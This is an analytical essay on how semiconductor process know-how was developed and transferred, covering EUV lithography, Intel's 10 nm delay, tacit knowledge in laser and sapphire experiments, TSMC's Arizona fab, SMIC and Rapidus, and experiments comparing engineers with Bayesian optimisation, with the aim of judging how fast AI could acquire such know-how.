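EUV lithography took over 30 years to develop, even though researchers understood much more of the physics in advance. The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is roughly *k*λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and *k* depends on the process. The best machines before EUV used 193 nm light with an NA of 1.35. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33, so at the same *k* they print features about 3.5 times smaller. Researchers could already do this calculation in the 1980s, but building the machine was hard.

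Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese telephone company NTT, wanted to print chips with X-rays but had no lens or mirror that could focus them. Then he read a paper by two American researchers on mirrors made of many thin layers, which reflected slightly longer wavelengths. He tested such mirrors and presented the first focused EUV images in 1986, to a highly sceptical audience (Hecht, 2023, *Hiroo Kinoshita*). Those images had a resolution of 4 μm, and by 1990 researchers at AT&T had reached 50 nm (Naulleau, 2019, *EUV Lithography*). The technique therefore took four years to go from first demonstration to 50 nm patterns, and another 29 to reach volume production.

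Both groups had used light from synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that are impractical for a fab. A production machine needed its own source, and theory showed why it had to be powerful. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light, so after a dozen of them only 0.7¹², or 1.4%, is left. If the mirrors reflected 65%, under 0.6% would be left, so a small flaw in the coatings would more than halve the light that gets through.

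ASML expected the mirrors to be the hardest part. They need layers less than 4 nm thick with almost no variation, and Kinoshita (2005), in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography*, notes that every component called for accuracy below a nanometre. But Zeiss showed fairly early that it could make the mirrors, and they dropped off the list of critical problems, according to Hofman (2022) in *Making EUV*, ASML's own history. The light source took much longer. In the design that was adopted, a laser hits 50,000 tiny droplets of tin a second, each of them twice, and turns them into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun.

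When the American research consortium compared six kinds of EUV source, it first rated the tin plasma, the eventual winner, last, and changed its mind only after several rounds of results, Hecht reports. Its experts already had access to the relevant physics. An ASML executive told Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV* that tin is efficient at converting energy into EUV light and that one could look this up. An AI might have ranked the six better, but it would still have needed experiments to learn how a tin source behaved at full power, next to mirrors that flying tin could ruin.

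The source's power stayed at a few watts for years. In 2013 its developer, Cymer, passed 10 watts by hitting each droplet with a weak pulse before the main one. Nanowerk (2014) put the output at 10 to 15 watts in April 2014, when a production machine needed at least 100 and the goal was 250. ASML had bought Cymer in 2013 and spent heavily on the problem, and sources reached 250 watts within about five years. After early successes, Cymer's engineers thought the work might be easier than they expected, but one of them told Hofman that they were wrong.

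Physicists could also predict a problem with resists. A photon of EUV light carries about 14 times as much energy as one at 193 nm, so the same dose contains about a fourteenth as many photons. The relative random variation in their number is therefore almost four times as large, which causes ragged edges and missing holes. A resist that needs less light makes a weak source more productive but increases this variation. Theory describes the trade-off well, but chemists still had to find resists that handled it acceptably, largely by making and testing them.

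After ASML shipped working machines, chipmakers still needed one or two process nodes to learn how to use them. They had to adjust masks, resists and design software together, because a change in one affected the others. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, predicted volume production in 2006, but it didn't begin until 2019.

Most of that time went into equipment and materials, some into practice at the chipmakers, and very little into finding new physics. Money and organisation also affected the pace. ASML gave the project only a small team in 2001, and power rose fastest after ASML's customers had invested in the company and it had bought Cymer. More effort earlier, from people or AI, would probably have helped. Later attempts, such as China's current one, at least start with the knowledge that tin works.

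### Intel's failure at 10 nm

Long experience was not enough to keep Intel's 10 nm process on schedule. Intel had been the world's best chip manufacturer for decades and ran its fabs by a famously strict method called Copy Exactly. It originally planned to make 10 nm chips in volume by about 2016, but in July 2015 it moved the date to the second half of 2017. It shipped a small number of chips in 2018 and reached volume production only in 2019.

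Intel had aimed to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors in the same area as on its 14 nm process, when the usual goal for a new node is a doubling. EUV machines weren't ready, so it had to print some layers in several passes with 193 nm light. Brian Krzanich, then the chief executive, told investors in April 2018 that some features took four, five or six patterning steps. Intel also used cobalt for some of the wiring and placed electrical contacts directly over the working part of the transistor, both of which were new.

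Extra passes lower yield. To use made-up numbers, suppose a chip has ten critical layers and each pass succeeds 99% of the time. With one pass per layer, about 90% of chips survive. With five passes per layer, only about 60% do, even if the team is as careful as before.

TSMC began volume production of a process with a similar density in 2018, also without EUV, so neither physics nor a lack of equipment explains Intel's failure. TSMC had taken smaller steps, putting an intermediate node into production in 2017 that it could learn from before moving on. Intel attempted several difficult changes at once, which made it harder to find out which one was spoiling the chips. Bob Swan, who succeeded Krzanich, later said that Intel had set more aggressive goals just as the work was getting harder.

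So the delay was due partly to poor judgement and partly to facts that nobody at Intel had learned yet. An AI with all of Intel's knowledge of 14 nm would have lacked those facts too, but it might have advised a more modest target, which could have saved several years. Experience seems to have been necessary but not sufficient, and some of it may have done harm, since a company that has always met aggressive targets has good reason to think it can do so again.

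### When calculation came first

Some advances did start at a desk. While the other founders of Fairchild were setting up furnaces and cameras in 1957, the physicist Jean Hoerni, in Moore's words, "sat at his desk and thought." Transistors at the time had exposed edges, where a speck of dust could ruin the device. Hoerni proposed covering the sensitive parts by leaving on a layer of oxide that engineers usually removed because they thought it was dirty.

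Fairchild didn't try Hoerni's idea for some time, partly because it needed four masks and the company's equipment made sets of three. Meanwhile a task force was hunting for dust in finished transistors. Its members learned to provoke the fault by tapping the case with a pencil, and they cleaned every part they could, but they never quite eliminated the fault. When Fairchild built Hoerni's transistor, dust inside the case no longer mattered unless a particle was big enough to bridge the contacts, so much of the task force's work became unnecessary. But yields were very low at first, and engineers had to remove particles from the resist and the air before yields matched those of the old design. Hoerni's "planar" process became the basis of the integrated circuit.

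Hoerni also calculated that Fairchild's transistors would switch faster if electric charge lingered in them for less time, although other engineers assumed that longer was always better. Gold was known to shorten the time, so he put some on the back of a wafer and heated it. The transistors became much faster and still amplified well enough. He used the calculation to decide what to try, and needed few experiments to confirm it.

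Theory also saved engineers routine work. They grow oxide by heating silicon in oxygen or steam, and they used to find the right heating time by trial and error. In 1965 Deal and Grove published an equation for calculating it, *x*² + *Ax* = *B*(*t* + τ), where *x* is the thickness, *t* is the time, and *A*, *B* and τ are constants for a given temperature and gas. While the layer is thin, the reaction at the silicon surface limits growth, and the layer thickens at a steady rate. Later, oxygen has to diffuse through the existing oxide, so growth slows. With the published constants for dry oxygen at 1,000 °C, 100 nm takes about 1.9 hours and 200 nm about 5.9. Once the constants have been measured, an engineer can calculate the time for any thickness in the equation's range instead of testing a wafer for each. But Deal says the equation is reliable only from 20 to 200 nm. Below that a different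 mechanism controls growth, so engineers had to go back to measurements for the gate oxides of later transistors, which were only a few nanometres thick.

Lithography has perhaps the best case of a calculation that changed the industry's direction. Around 2000, companies were preparing to move from 193 nm light to 157 nm, which needed new lasers and lenses made of a crystal that was difficult to work with. In 2002 Burn Lin of TSMC pointed out that they could keep using 193 nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 at that wavelength, which shortens the light's wavelength to 134 nm, less than 157 nm. The industry soon dropped the 157 nm programme. Engineers then spent about five years dealing with bubbles, stains and other problems before the water-based machines made chips in volume.

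Computational lithography, the software that calculates corrections to a mask's shapes, probably saves more trial and error than anything else in a fab. A mask for an advanced chip contains billions of shapes, and the right correction for each depends on its neighbours. Finding them by experiment would mean making a mask, printing it, measuring the errors and starting again, which no company could do for billions of shapes. Software can work out nearly all of the corrections before anyone makes a mask, because physicists understand very well how light behaves. They know much less about how a resist reacts, so the software saves much less work on the chemistry, and engineers still need test wafers.

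Some of Fairchild's early successes also went against theory. Moore needed one metal that would make good contact with two types of silicon. Everyone expected aluminium to fail on one of them. Noyce understood the objection best, but he suggested trying it anyway. It worked almost perfectly, and years passed before anyone understood why. An AI that trusted the textbooks of 1958 might have ruled out aluminium. But the test was cheap, and an AI that could run many cheap tests would have had little reason to rule anything out.

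### Eighteen times the effort

These cases are a small and unsystematic sample. The best-known industry-wide evidence concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

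In a 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated the number of researchers in the chip industry from spending rather than counting them directly. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average pay of male graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing at about 35% a year. The industry-wide increase ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending they included.

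An 18-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times, so each doubling of effort coincided with roughly five doublings of the transistor count. That ratio is close to the *r* of about 5 that Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives for computation per dollar. The same history can be read as discouraging, because effort had to grow so much, or as encouraging, because the return on each doubling of effort was so high.

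The choice of unit has drawn criticism. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that the fall in productivity follows from defining an idea as a fixed percentage increase in the transistor count. If an idea added a fixed number of transistors instead, researchers would have become about 64,000 times more productive. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that a doubling today adds vastly more transistors than one in 1970, so it unsurprisingly takes more work. This is a fair complaint about the word "harder", but percentages are more useful for forecasting AI hardware because the question is how soon the next doubling will come.

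Bloom and colleagues' figures can't show how much know-how mattered, because research spending covers salaries, machines and test wafers alike. Effort may have risen because the physics became more difficult, because experiments became more expensive, or because rival companies each had to rediscover what the others kept secret, and the total would look the same in each case. AI could help a lot with the repeated discovery if it worked for several companies at once, but much less with the cost of experiments.

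Industry-wide figures also hide individual stalls, because one technology could be stuck for a decade without slowing the industry as long as engineers had alternatives. In 2014, when the data end, EUV was already eight years behind Benschop's original forecast. Transistor counts had still grown at the usual rate because chipmakers had found other ways to advance, such as putting water under the lens and printing one layer in several passes.

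## Whether chipmaking know-how can be moved to a newcomer, and how fast

The engineers who learned to control sodium and EUV light had to discover things nobody knew. An AI system making today's chips would have an easier job, because people at TSMC, ASML and their suppliers already know most of what it would need. The nearest human equivalent is a newcomer copying a technology that works somewhere else. How well newcomers have done has depended heavily on whether they had only published papers or the original factory, its staff and its records.

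The comparison is imperfect because an AI could read far more than any human newcomer, but the humans could visit a laboratory and handle the equipment.

### Building a laser from papers

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes British laboratories' attempts to copy a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated the laser in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. It worked at atmospheric pressure, where an electrical discharge normally collapses into an arc instead of spreading through the gas. The Canadians prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to form. The laser was neither large nor expensive, at about £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

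In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Success was easy to judge, because a laser either works or doesn't. To find the laboratories, he asked each for the names of others, then checked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every British physics department and searching grant applications and journals. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

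Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using unpublished reports as well as journal articles. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Even then, the first attempt often failed, and they had to call or visit again. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

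The papers left out how short one electrical lead had to be. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them. Collins explained to Physics Today that someone working from a diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, would stop the laser from working. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode and would have built one too. An AI that knew electronics might well have worked out that the lead had to be short, since textbooks explain what a long wire does to a fast pulse.

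Experts also passed on unnecessary requirements. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very accurate. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations couldn't make the electrodes at all. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thinks better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

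The study has clear limits as evidence about chips. Collins acknowledges that he chose the laser partly because it suited his argument. The early papers were also deliberately incomplete. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article should prove you have done something without enabling anyone else to do it, and a British scientist described telling visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Some of the missing knowledge was therefore secret rather than tacit, and better papers could have supplied it. A later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. When Collins wrote, an American university was trying to build a laser from that article, although it had begun by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

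Collins also accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without help. A British defence laboratory and a French one built a more advanced version at most six months after the Canadians. Reinvention was practical because a failed laser cost little and a new attempt took days or weeks. A newcomer to chipmaking would need a fab to learn by the same trial and error.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

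*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a much longer delay. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that keeps vibrating for a long time once set in motion. The quality factor, *Q*, measures this. In a crystal vibrating at frequency *f*, the vibration takes *Q*/(π*f*) seconds to shrink to about 37% of its original size. At 40 kHz, a typical frequency in these experiments, this takes about 13 minutes if *Q* is 10⁸.

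A team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire about 20 years earlier. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the result, but nobody outside Moscow measured more than about 5 × 10⁷ until the summer of 1999.

The hard part was holding the crystal. It hung in a loop of thread, and friction at the thread or the clamp drained energy and made the *Q* look too low. In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then worked for a week in Glasgow, but they still could not measure a high *Q*. The Glasgow group spent three more weeks trying 20 different suspensions on a crystal the Russian had left behind, then learned that this crystal had never been as good as he had said. He returned the next summer with another one, and after a further week they measured a *Q* above 10⁸. By September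 one of the Glasgow team had reportedly repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Glasgow group learned from the visits to use fine silk instead of steel piano wire, to keep the thread very short, and to grease it with lard or by running it behind an ear. They also learned to pump out the air for only half as long before trial runs, which left time for more runs. Most of all, according to the group's leader, they learned patience. The Russian would spend days making tiny changes to the set-up before he believed a figure they would have accepted after a morning.

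The Russian team had already described some of this in a book published in English in 1985. They mentioned that grease was important, gave pork fat as an example and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. But a reader could easily take the drawing for a rough sketch, and the book didn't explain how much care each detail needed. An AI might have learned more from the book by treating every detail as potentially important and testing them one at a time. It would also have no trouble being patient, although each run would still take up the vacuum chamber.

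Collins attributes only some of the 20 years to tacit knowledge. The Cold War had kept the groups apart, some Western physicists doubted the result, and the Russians suggested that their crystals might have been special ones made for military use. An Australian group also briefly reported in July 1999 that it had matched the Russian values independently, with a tungsten wire. Nature's editorial on the case, *A little knowledge* (2014), calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". The time from the first visit to the first success, about a year, is probably a better guide to how long the transfer took. The two groups worked together for around three weeks of that year.

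### Copying what nobody understands

Intel had all the access that the laser builders lacked when it moved a process from its development laboratory to a new fab. It owned the records, employed the experts, and could order the same machines. It still ran into trouble because it let engineers at the new fab improve the equipment and settings as they went. With its 0.8-micron process, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and yields took about a year to catch up.

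Intel then adopted a policy called Copy Exactly. Engineers at the new site had to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, the Intel leader who imposed the policy recalled someone asking whether the 21 people in the room would get to vote on it. The answer was yes, but "I have 22 votes." According to China Daily (2006), engineers even tried to match the colour of workers' gloves and the type of fluorescent lighting. Employees from other fabs spent more than a year at the development laboratory in Oregon, each learning a small part of the new process.

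Intel went this far because its engineers had found that air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water could affect the chips, and in one case the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. Nobody could list all such details in advance. Differences between two fabs can also interact. A new fab that differs from the old one in 10 ways has 45 pairs of differences that might cause a fault together, and one that differs in 100 ways has 4,950.

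Engineers compared the two fabs at four levels: what went into each machine, what came out of each step, how small test structures performed, and how the finished chips performed. Intel required them to find the cause of any mismatch and forbade them to compensate by adjusting another setting. During one transfer, a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring. Engineers traced it to a typing error in a recipe in only a week because so little else differed between the fabs. Intel thought the search would otherwise have taken many weeks. New fabs began to match the original's yield from their first wafers.

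The policy made sense only because even Intel did not fully understand its own process. If Intel had known which details mattered, it could have ignored the colour of the gloves. Because nobody had a complete explanation of the process, an AI could not have got one from Intel's engineers, however long it questioned them.

Still, the new fabs Intel built with Copy Exactly worked. A newcomer can therefore learn to make chips without knowing why the process works, provided that it can measure the original in detail and buy the same machines. An AI would also be well suited to comparing many thousands of settings between two factories. But this kind of copying works only from inside the company, and Intel did not use Copy Exactly to develop new processes. Its later trouble at 10 nm came before it had a working process to copy.

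### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC set out to make its first Arizona fab a copy of a 5 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan. *Why is TSMC Building a Fab in the American Desert?* (Chang, 2022) describes how engineers in Taiwan wrote out production and maintenance procedures, drew detailed charts of the whole process and translated the material into English. Even with documentation this thorough, TSMC also planned to train American engineers in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months.

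TSMC also sent many employees from Taiwan to Arizona. Rest of World found that about half of the 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. By May 2025 the workforce had grown to 3,000, more than half of them hired in America, according to Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025). Most of the Taiwanese were there temporarily to train new staff.

*Chips in the Desert* (Bue, 2026), a case study of the project, describes a lawsuit in which employees alleged that managers held meetings entirely in Mandarin and insulted American workers. TSMC denies the allegations. If they are true, some of the American staff missed the conversations in which people learn what the written procedures leave out.

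Construction of TSMC's Arizona fab began in April 2021, and the company hoped to start production by late 2024, according to Fortune (2023). In July 2023 it postponed the date to 2025. *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* (Shilov, 2023) reports that TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a shortage of workers who knew how to install equipment in a fab. TSMC sent hundreds of experienced people from Taiwan to help. A local union leader called the complaint inaccurate, saying that Arizona workers had been building fabs for Intel for decades without comparable delays. He accused TSMC of looking for an excuse to bring in cheaper labour.

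Other causes had nothing to do with skill. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in a speech in Taiwan that the fab had taken at least twice as long to build as one there, and that every step needed a permit, Reuters reported. Arizona also lacked regulations for building chip plants, so TSMC paid for experts to work on them with the local government. They ended up with 18,000 rules, which cost $35 million, according to Wen-Yee Lee, who covered the same speech. Half of the construction workers came from Texas. Sulphuric acid was so expensive in America that TSMC shipped it from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucked it to Arizona.

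Bue notes that TSMC avoided a full federal environmental impact statement, which usually takes about four and a half years, because Congress exempted projects that had started building before they received federal money.

TSMC began building its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in April 2022 and finished in two years, with a special permit process and contractors who adapted easily to its way of working. The company had the same experience to draw on in Arizona but built much more slowly there, so most of the difference can't be due to missing process know-how. The Arizona project was far larger and more complex, however, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of permits and culture.

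In the end, production was barely late. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the first fab has made 4 nm-class chips in high volume since late 2024. That is about three and a half years after construction began, within the three to five years that Wei allows to build and ramp up any fab. The president of TSMC's American division said on a webinar in October 2024 that the yield, or share of usable chips, was about 4 percentage points higher than in comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to a listener quoted by Fortune (2024).

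That is a second-hand report of an executive's claim about early production, and the fab had new machines and a process that TSMC had already refined in Taiwan. Still, if essential know-how had stayed behind, yields should have been much lower than in Taiwan, and nothing suggests that they were. The fab is expensive to run, with costs that TSMC's founder put at least 50% above Taiwan's, but it was contributing to profits by July 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

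The second Arizona fab shows how long the process takes even after this practice. TSMC finished the structure in 2025, was due to start moving machines in during the last quarter of 2026 and aims to make 3 nm chips in volume in the second half of 2027. Before then, it has to install the equipment and get the line to produce good chips consistently, and customers have to check their designs on it. TSMC has made 3 nm chips in Taiwan since late 2022, so Arizona will be nearly five years behind. Much of that gap is deliberate, because TSMC prefers to start new nodes close to its researchers. TSMC evidently thinks the transfer is worth repeating, since it broke ground on a fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, joined by its customer AMD (AMD, 2026).

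### Hired experts without the machines

China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, got much of its know-how by hiring people without the consent of the companies that had trained them. TSMC sued it twice over trade secrets in the 2000s, and SMIC paid to settle both cases. In 2017 it hired Liang Mong-song, a former head of research at TSMC who had since worked for Samsung, as co-chief executive. SMIC's most advanced chips at the time were 28 nm. It was making 14 nm chips in volume by the end of 2019 and shipping a simple 7 nm chip by 2021. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a much more complex 7 nm processor made by SMIC.

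Under Liang, SMIC went from 28 nm to its first 7 nm chip in less than four years, while TSMC had taken about six and a half. Liang had left TSMC in 2009, long before it had a 7 nm process, so he can't have brought the recipe for one with him. But he knew how to develop such a process, and SMIC knew from TSMC's example that 7 nm was possible without EUV. Hiring the right people seems to have saved SMIC several years.

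Progress after that was slower, because Liang's experience couldn't make up for the lack of an EUV machine. SMIC ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not let ASML deliver it. SMIC has had to print its finest layers in several expensive passes of 193 nm light, as Intel did at 10 nm. By the end of 2025 it had a process denser than its original 7 nm one but still less dense than the 5 nm process that TSMC put into production in 2020.

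China has also been trying to build an EUV machine. In December 2025 a Reuters investigation described a prototype that a team including former ASML engineers had finished in Shenzhen in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates were taking lithography components apart and putting them back together, with a camera filming each desk. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

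It had still made no chips by August 2026, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October China was advertising a breakthrough in EUV, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was not convinced that China had come close to ASML. A Chinese start-up has demonstrated a 15-watt light source with 90% domestic components, but Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes it as years from viability.

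ASML's own light source produced about fifteen watts in April 2014, five years before EUV machines went into volume production. If the Chinese source improved as fast as ASML's did and nothing else held the machine back, the machine would be ready around 2031. Using ASML's history as a guide, Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, expect commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s, though they acknowledge that Chinese companies can learn from ASML's path and have a great deal of state support. The light source is only one part of a machine with more than 100,000 components, and ASML buys from 5,100 suppliers.

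The same forecast puts Chinese versions of the older water-based 193 nm machines in the mid-2030s. The technology dates from the 2000s, but the optics are difficult to make. In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Huawei is paying for the development of Chinese lithography machines and pushing them into SMIC's fabs. The most important of these machines uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. James puts the target for Chinese machines of this older type at five a year, while ASML makes 130. Chinese companies have done far better with etching and deposition machines.

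Former ASML engineers know how to assemble an EUV machine and make its parts work together, but the know-how for polishing its mirrors is at Zeiss.

### Money, licences and partners

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, has the consent that SMIC lacked. Japanese companies had stopped trying to make the most advanced logic chips at about 40 nm, and Rapidus is trying to jump from there to 2 nm. It licensed IBM's 2 nm technology, sent about 150 engineers to work with IBM's researchers in Albany, New York, and received very large subsidies from the Japanese government. It could also buy EUV machines. Rapidus began building its fab in September 2023, started up a pilot line in April 2025, and announced that July that its first 2 nm transistors worked.

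Less than three years after it was founded, and before it had any products, Rapidus had working transistors of a kind that only a handful of other companies could make. But working transistors are little evidence of good yield. IBM had made 2 nm chips in its laboratory and had sold its own fabs years earlier, so it could not teach Rapidus how to make the process work on thousands of wafers a day. Rapidus has to learn that through its own wafer runs. It plans to reach volume production in 2027, about five years after it was founded. It also needs customers willing to trust an unproven supplier, and a shortage of them could delay it even if the engineering goes well.

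Terafab, the giant fab project that Tesla and SpaceX announced in March 2026, has even less experience of its own and probably easier access to money. It has a guaranteed customer, since both companies want the chips, and it has Intel as a partner. The project is too new to show whether this combination works. But Elon Musk, who tends to be confident about what his companies can do alone, still chose to bring in an existing chipmaker, and an AI developer in a hurry would probably do the same.

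### Years, or a few hundred experts

| Case | What the newcomer had | What was missing | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas laser, from papers only | Articles and reports | Practice, and details kept secret | No success by 1974 | No working laser |
| Sapphire measurement | Articles and a book, then visits | Practice, trust | About 20 years, the last one with visits | Matched Moscow's result |
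| Intel's new fabs | Records, staff and identical machines | A full explanation of the process | Over a year of training | Same yield from the first wafers |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | Records, staff and machines | Permits, local suppliers, skilled installers | 3.5 years | Yield reportedly above Taiwan's |
| SMIC at 7 nm | Hired experts | EUV machines | Under 4 years | Working chips at high cost |
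| Chinese EUV machine | Former ASML engineers, old parts | Zeiss's optics, ASML's suppliers | Unfinished | Light but no chips by August 2026 |
| Rapidus | IBM's licence and training, money | Experience of volume production | 5 years planned | Working transistors in 2025 |
| Terafab | Money, customers, Intel's help | Experience of its own | Announced in 2026 | None yet |

Someone who thinks know-how will hold AI back can cite the times in the table. No newcomer listed there has gone from nothing to volume production of advanced chips in less than three years. TSMC took three and a half years to copy its own process with its own staff, and transfers that relied on documents alone have the worst record. These newcomers were also trying to match a fixed process. At the pace TSMC introduces new nodes, a newcomer whose transfer takes three and a half years is between one and two nodes behind when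 it succeeds.

The opposite reading is that a determined newcomer with money and a few hundred of the right people can acquire existing know-how in one or two years, and that the rest of the delay has other causes. In Arizona, most of the time went on permits, construction and installing machines. The American engineers trained in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months while others put up the building, so their training may not have lengthened the project. The Glasgow physicists learned in three weeks of shared work what the West had not learned from 20 years of publications. SMIC caught up by several nodes with the help of a fairly small number of hired experts.

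The second reading fits the evidence better when the owner of the know-how cooperates. The training periods at Intel and TSMC, both between one and two years, are the most direct measurements of how long it takes to pass on process know-how. Each trainee had to learn separately. If an AI could learn the same things at all, it would need to learn them only once for every copy to know them. That would be a large advantage over TSMC, which has to train new engineers for each new fab.

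But all the successful transfers relied on people working side by side with someone who already had the skill. Nobody has moved a chip process to a newcomer that could only watch through cameras and give instructions. The engineers Intel sent to Oregon could notice a smell, feel a loose fitting or ask about something they had seen a colleague do. An AI would depend on what technicians and sensors reported to it. Experiments in which AI guides novices through cleanroom work have only begun to test how much this matters.

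Without cooperation, the slower reading is more convincing, mostly because of equipment. Export controls keep SMIC from buying EUV machines, which its engineers could presumably learn to use. But the controls work only because nobody in China knows how to make the machines. If Chinese companies could polish mirrors as well as Zeiss, the Dutch export controls would not matter much. A shortage of equipment at one company is often a shortage of know-how further up the supply chain, which hiring process engineers does not fix.

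How much an AI would have to learn therefore depends a great deal on whether existing companies would work with it. If it worked with TSMC, it could use machines that others already knew how to make, and would have to learn only TSMC's part of the job. Without the existing suppliers, it would be in something like China's position, and would have to relearn the work of thousands of companies before it could make its first advanced chip.

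## Whether AI can learn or replace process know-how

An AI can't learn by standing next to a skilled engineer, as the staff of successful newcomers did, but it could learn the know-how from records, recordings and conversations. Alternatively, it could find good recipes by its own methods, without learning what the engineers know. Researchers have tried both approaches on small parts of chipmaking. Most of the tests used simulated equipment, and several used models that are now well behind the best.

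### A game with a simulated etching machine

The most carefully controlled test, and one of the oldest, dates from 2023, when Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research turned recipe development into a game. Players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. They chose values for 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows, and a simulator returned six measurements and a cross-sectional picture of the hole. A recipe succeeded only if all six measurements were within tolerance. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and microscopy, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for the machine, which is roughly what Lam actually pays. A random recipe had about a 0.003% chance of success.

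Six process engineers with PhDs played, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They ordered about four recipes per batch and nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time. All improved quickly at first, then slowed because they struggled to get all six measurements right at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. The winner, a senior engineer, reached the target for $105,000, which pays for 84 recipes at four per batch.

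They competed against three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for situations where each experiment is expensive. The algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses it to predict how well untried recipes will work and how uncertain each prediction is. It picks the next recipe by balancing good predicted results against the benefit of testing where predictions are uncertain. Each version was run 100 times, starting from 32 random recipes, and the researchers stopped any run that became more expensive than the winning engineer's. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer, and 11 of those came from the same version. The researchers let one run continue past the limit, and it reached the target for $739,000.

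The engineers had a slight price advantage. The algorithms ordered recipes one at a time for $2,000 each, while an engineer who ordered four at once paid $1,250 each. But the $739,000 run must have used nearly 400 recipes, which would have cost almost $500,000 even at $1,250 each.

A bigger reason for caution is that the algorithms had no prior knowledge of physics, couldn't use the pictures, and had to discover from scratch what each setting did. The game therefore shows how expensive it is to search without any know-how, but it is a poor guide to language models, which have been trained on textbooks about plasma etching.

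### What the expert's start was worth

Kanarik and colleagues then gave the winning engineer's early results to an algorithm, which chose all the remaining recipes. They tried five handover points, from A (the earliest) to E. At point A, only 20% to 43% of runs reached the target for less than the engineer's $105,000, depending on the algorithm. Later handovers did better until point C, where the best algorithm reached the target for a median total of $52,000, about half what the engineer had spent alone. After point C, the total cost rose again.

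The cost falls on the left of the V because each of the expert's results helps the algorithm find the promising region. It rises on the right because the engineer has reached the slow final stage, where each recipe costs as much as before but gives the algorithm little information it couldn't have got for less by choosing its own recipes. The best time to hand over depends on the engineer and the algorithm, and the researchers could find it only by playing the game hundreds of times. Kanarik said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI And Engineering Expertise In The Fab* that handing over slightly early or late still saves money. She added that Lam was applying the method to real wafers, but gave no figures.

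The expert also told the algorithms which range of each setting to search. This raised a random recipe's chance of success about 90-fold, from 0.003% to 0.27%, though both percentages are rough because they rest on one success and about seven, respectively. Finding a winning recipe at the original odds takes about 15 bits of information, and the ranges alone supplied six or seven of them. An engineer could write these ranges on a single sheet of paper, so at least in this game, a large part of what the algorithms lacked was knowledge that is easy to put into words.

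The engineers' remaining advantage, choosing good early experiments, is harder to write down, but it disappeared before the end. In the final stage, where the senior engineers had the most trouble, years of experience helped less than an algorithm that could vary all 11 settings at once. Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers to find it hard to accept recipes that nobody can explain, and to be tempted to interfere when an algorithm tries something that looks wasteful.

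### Models that have read the textbooks

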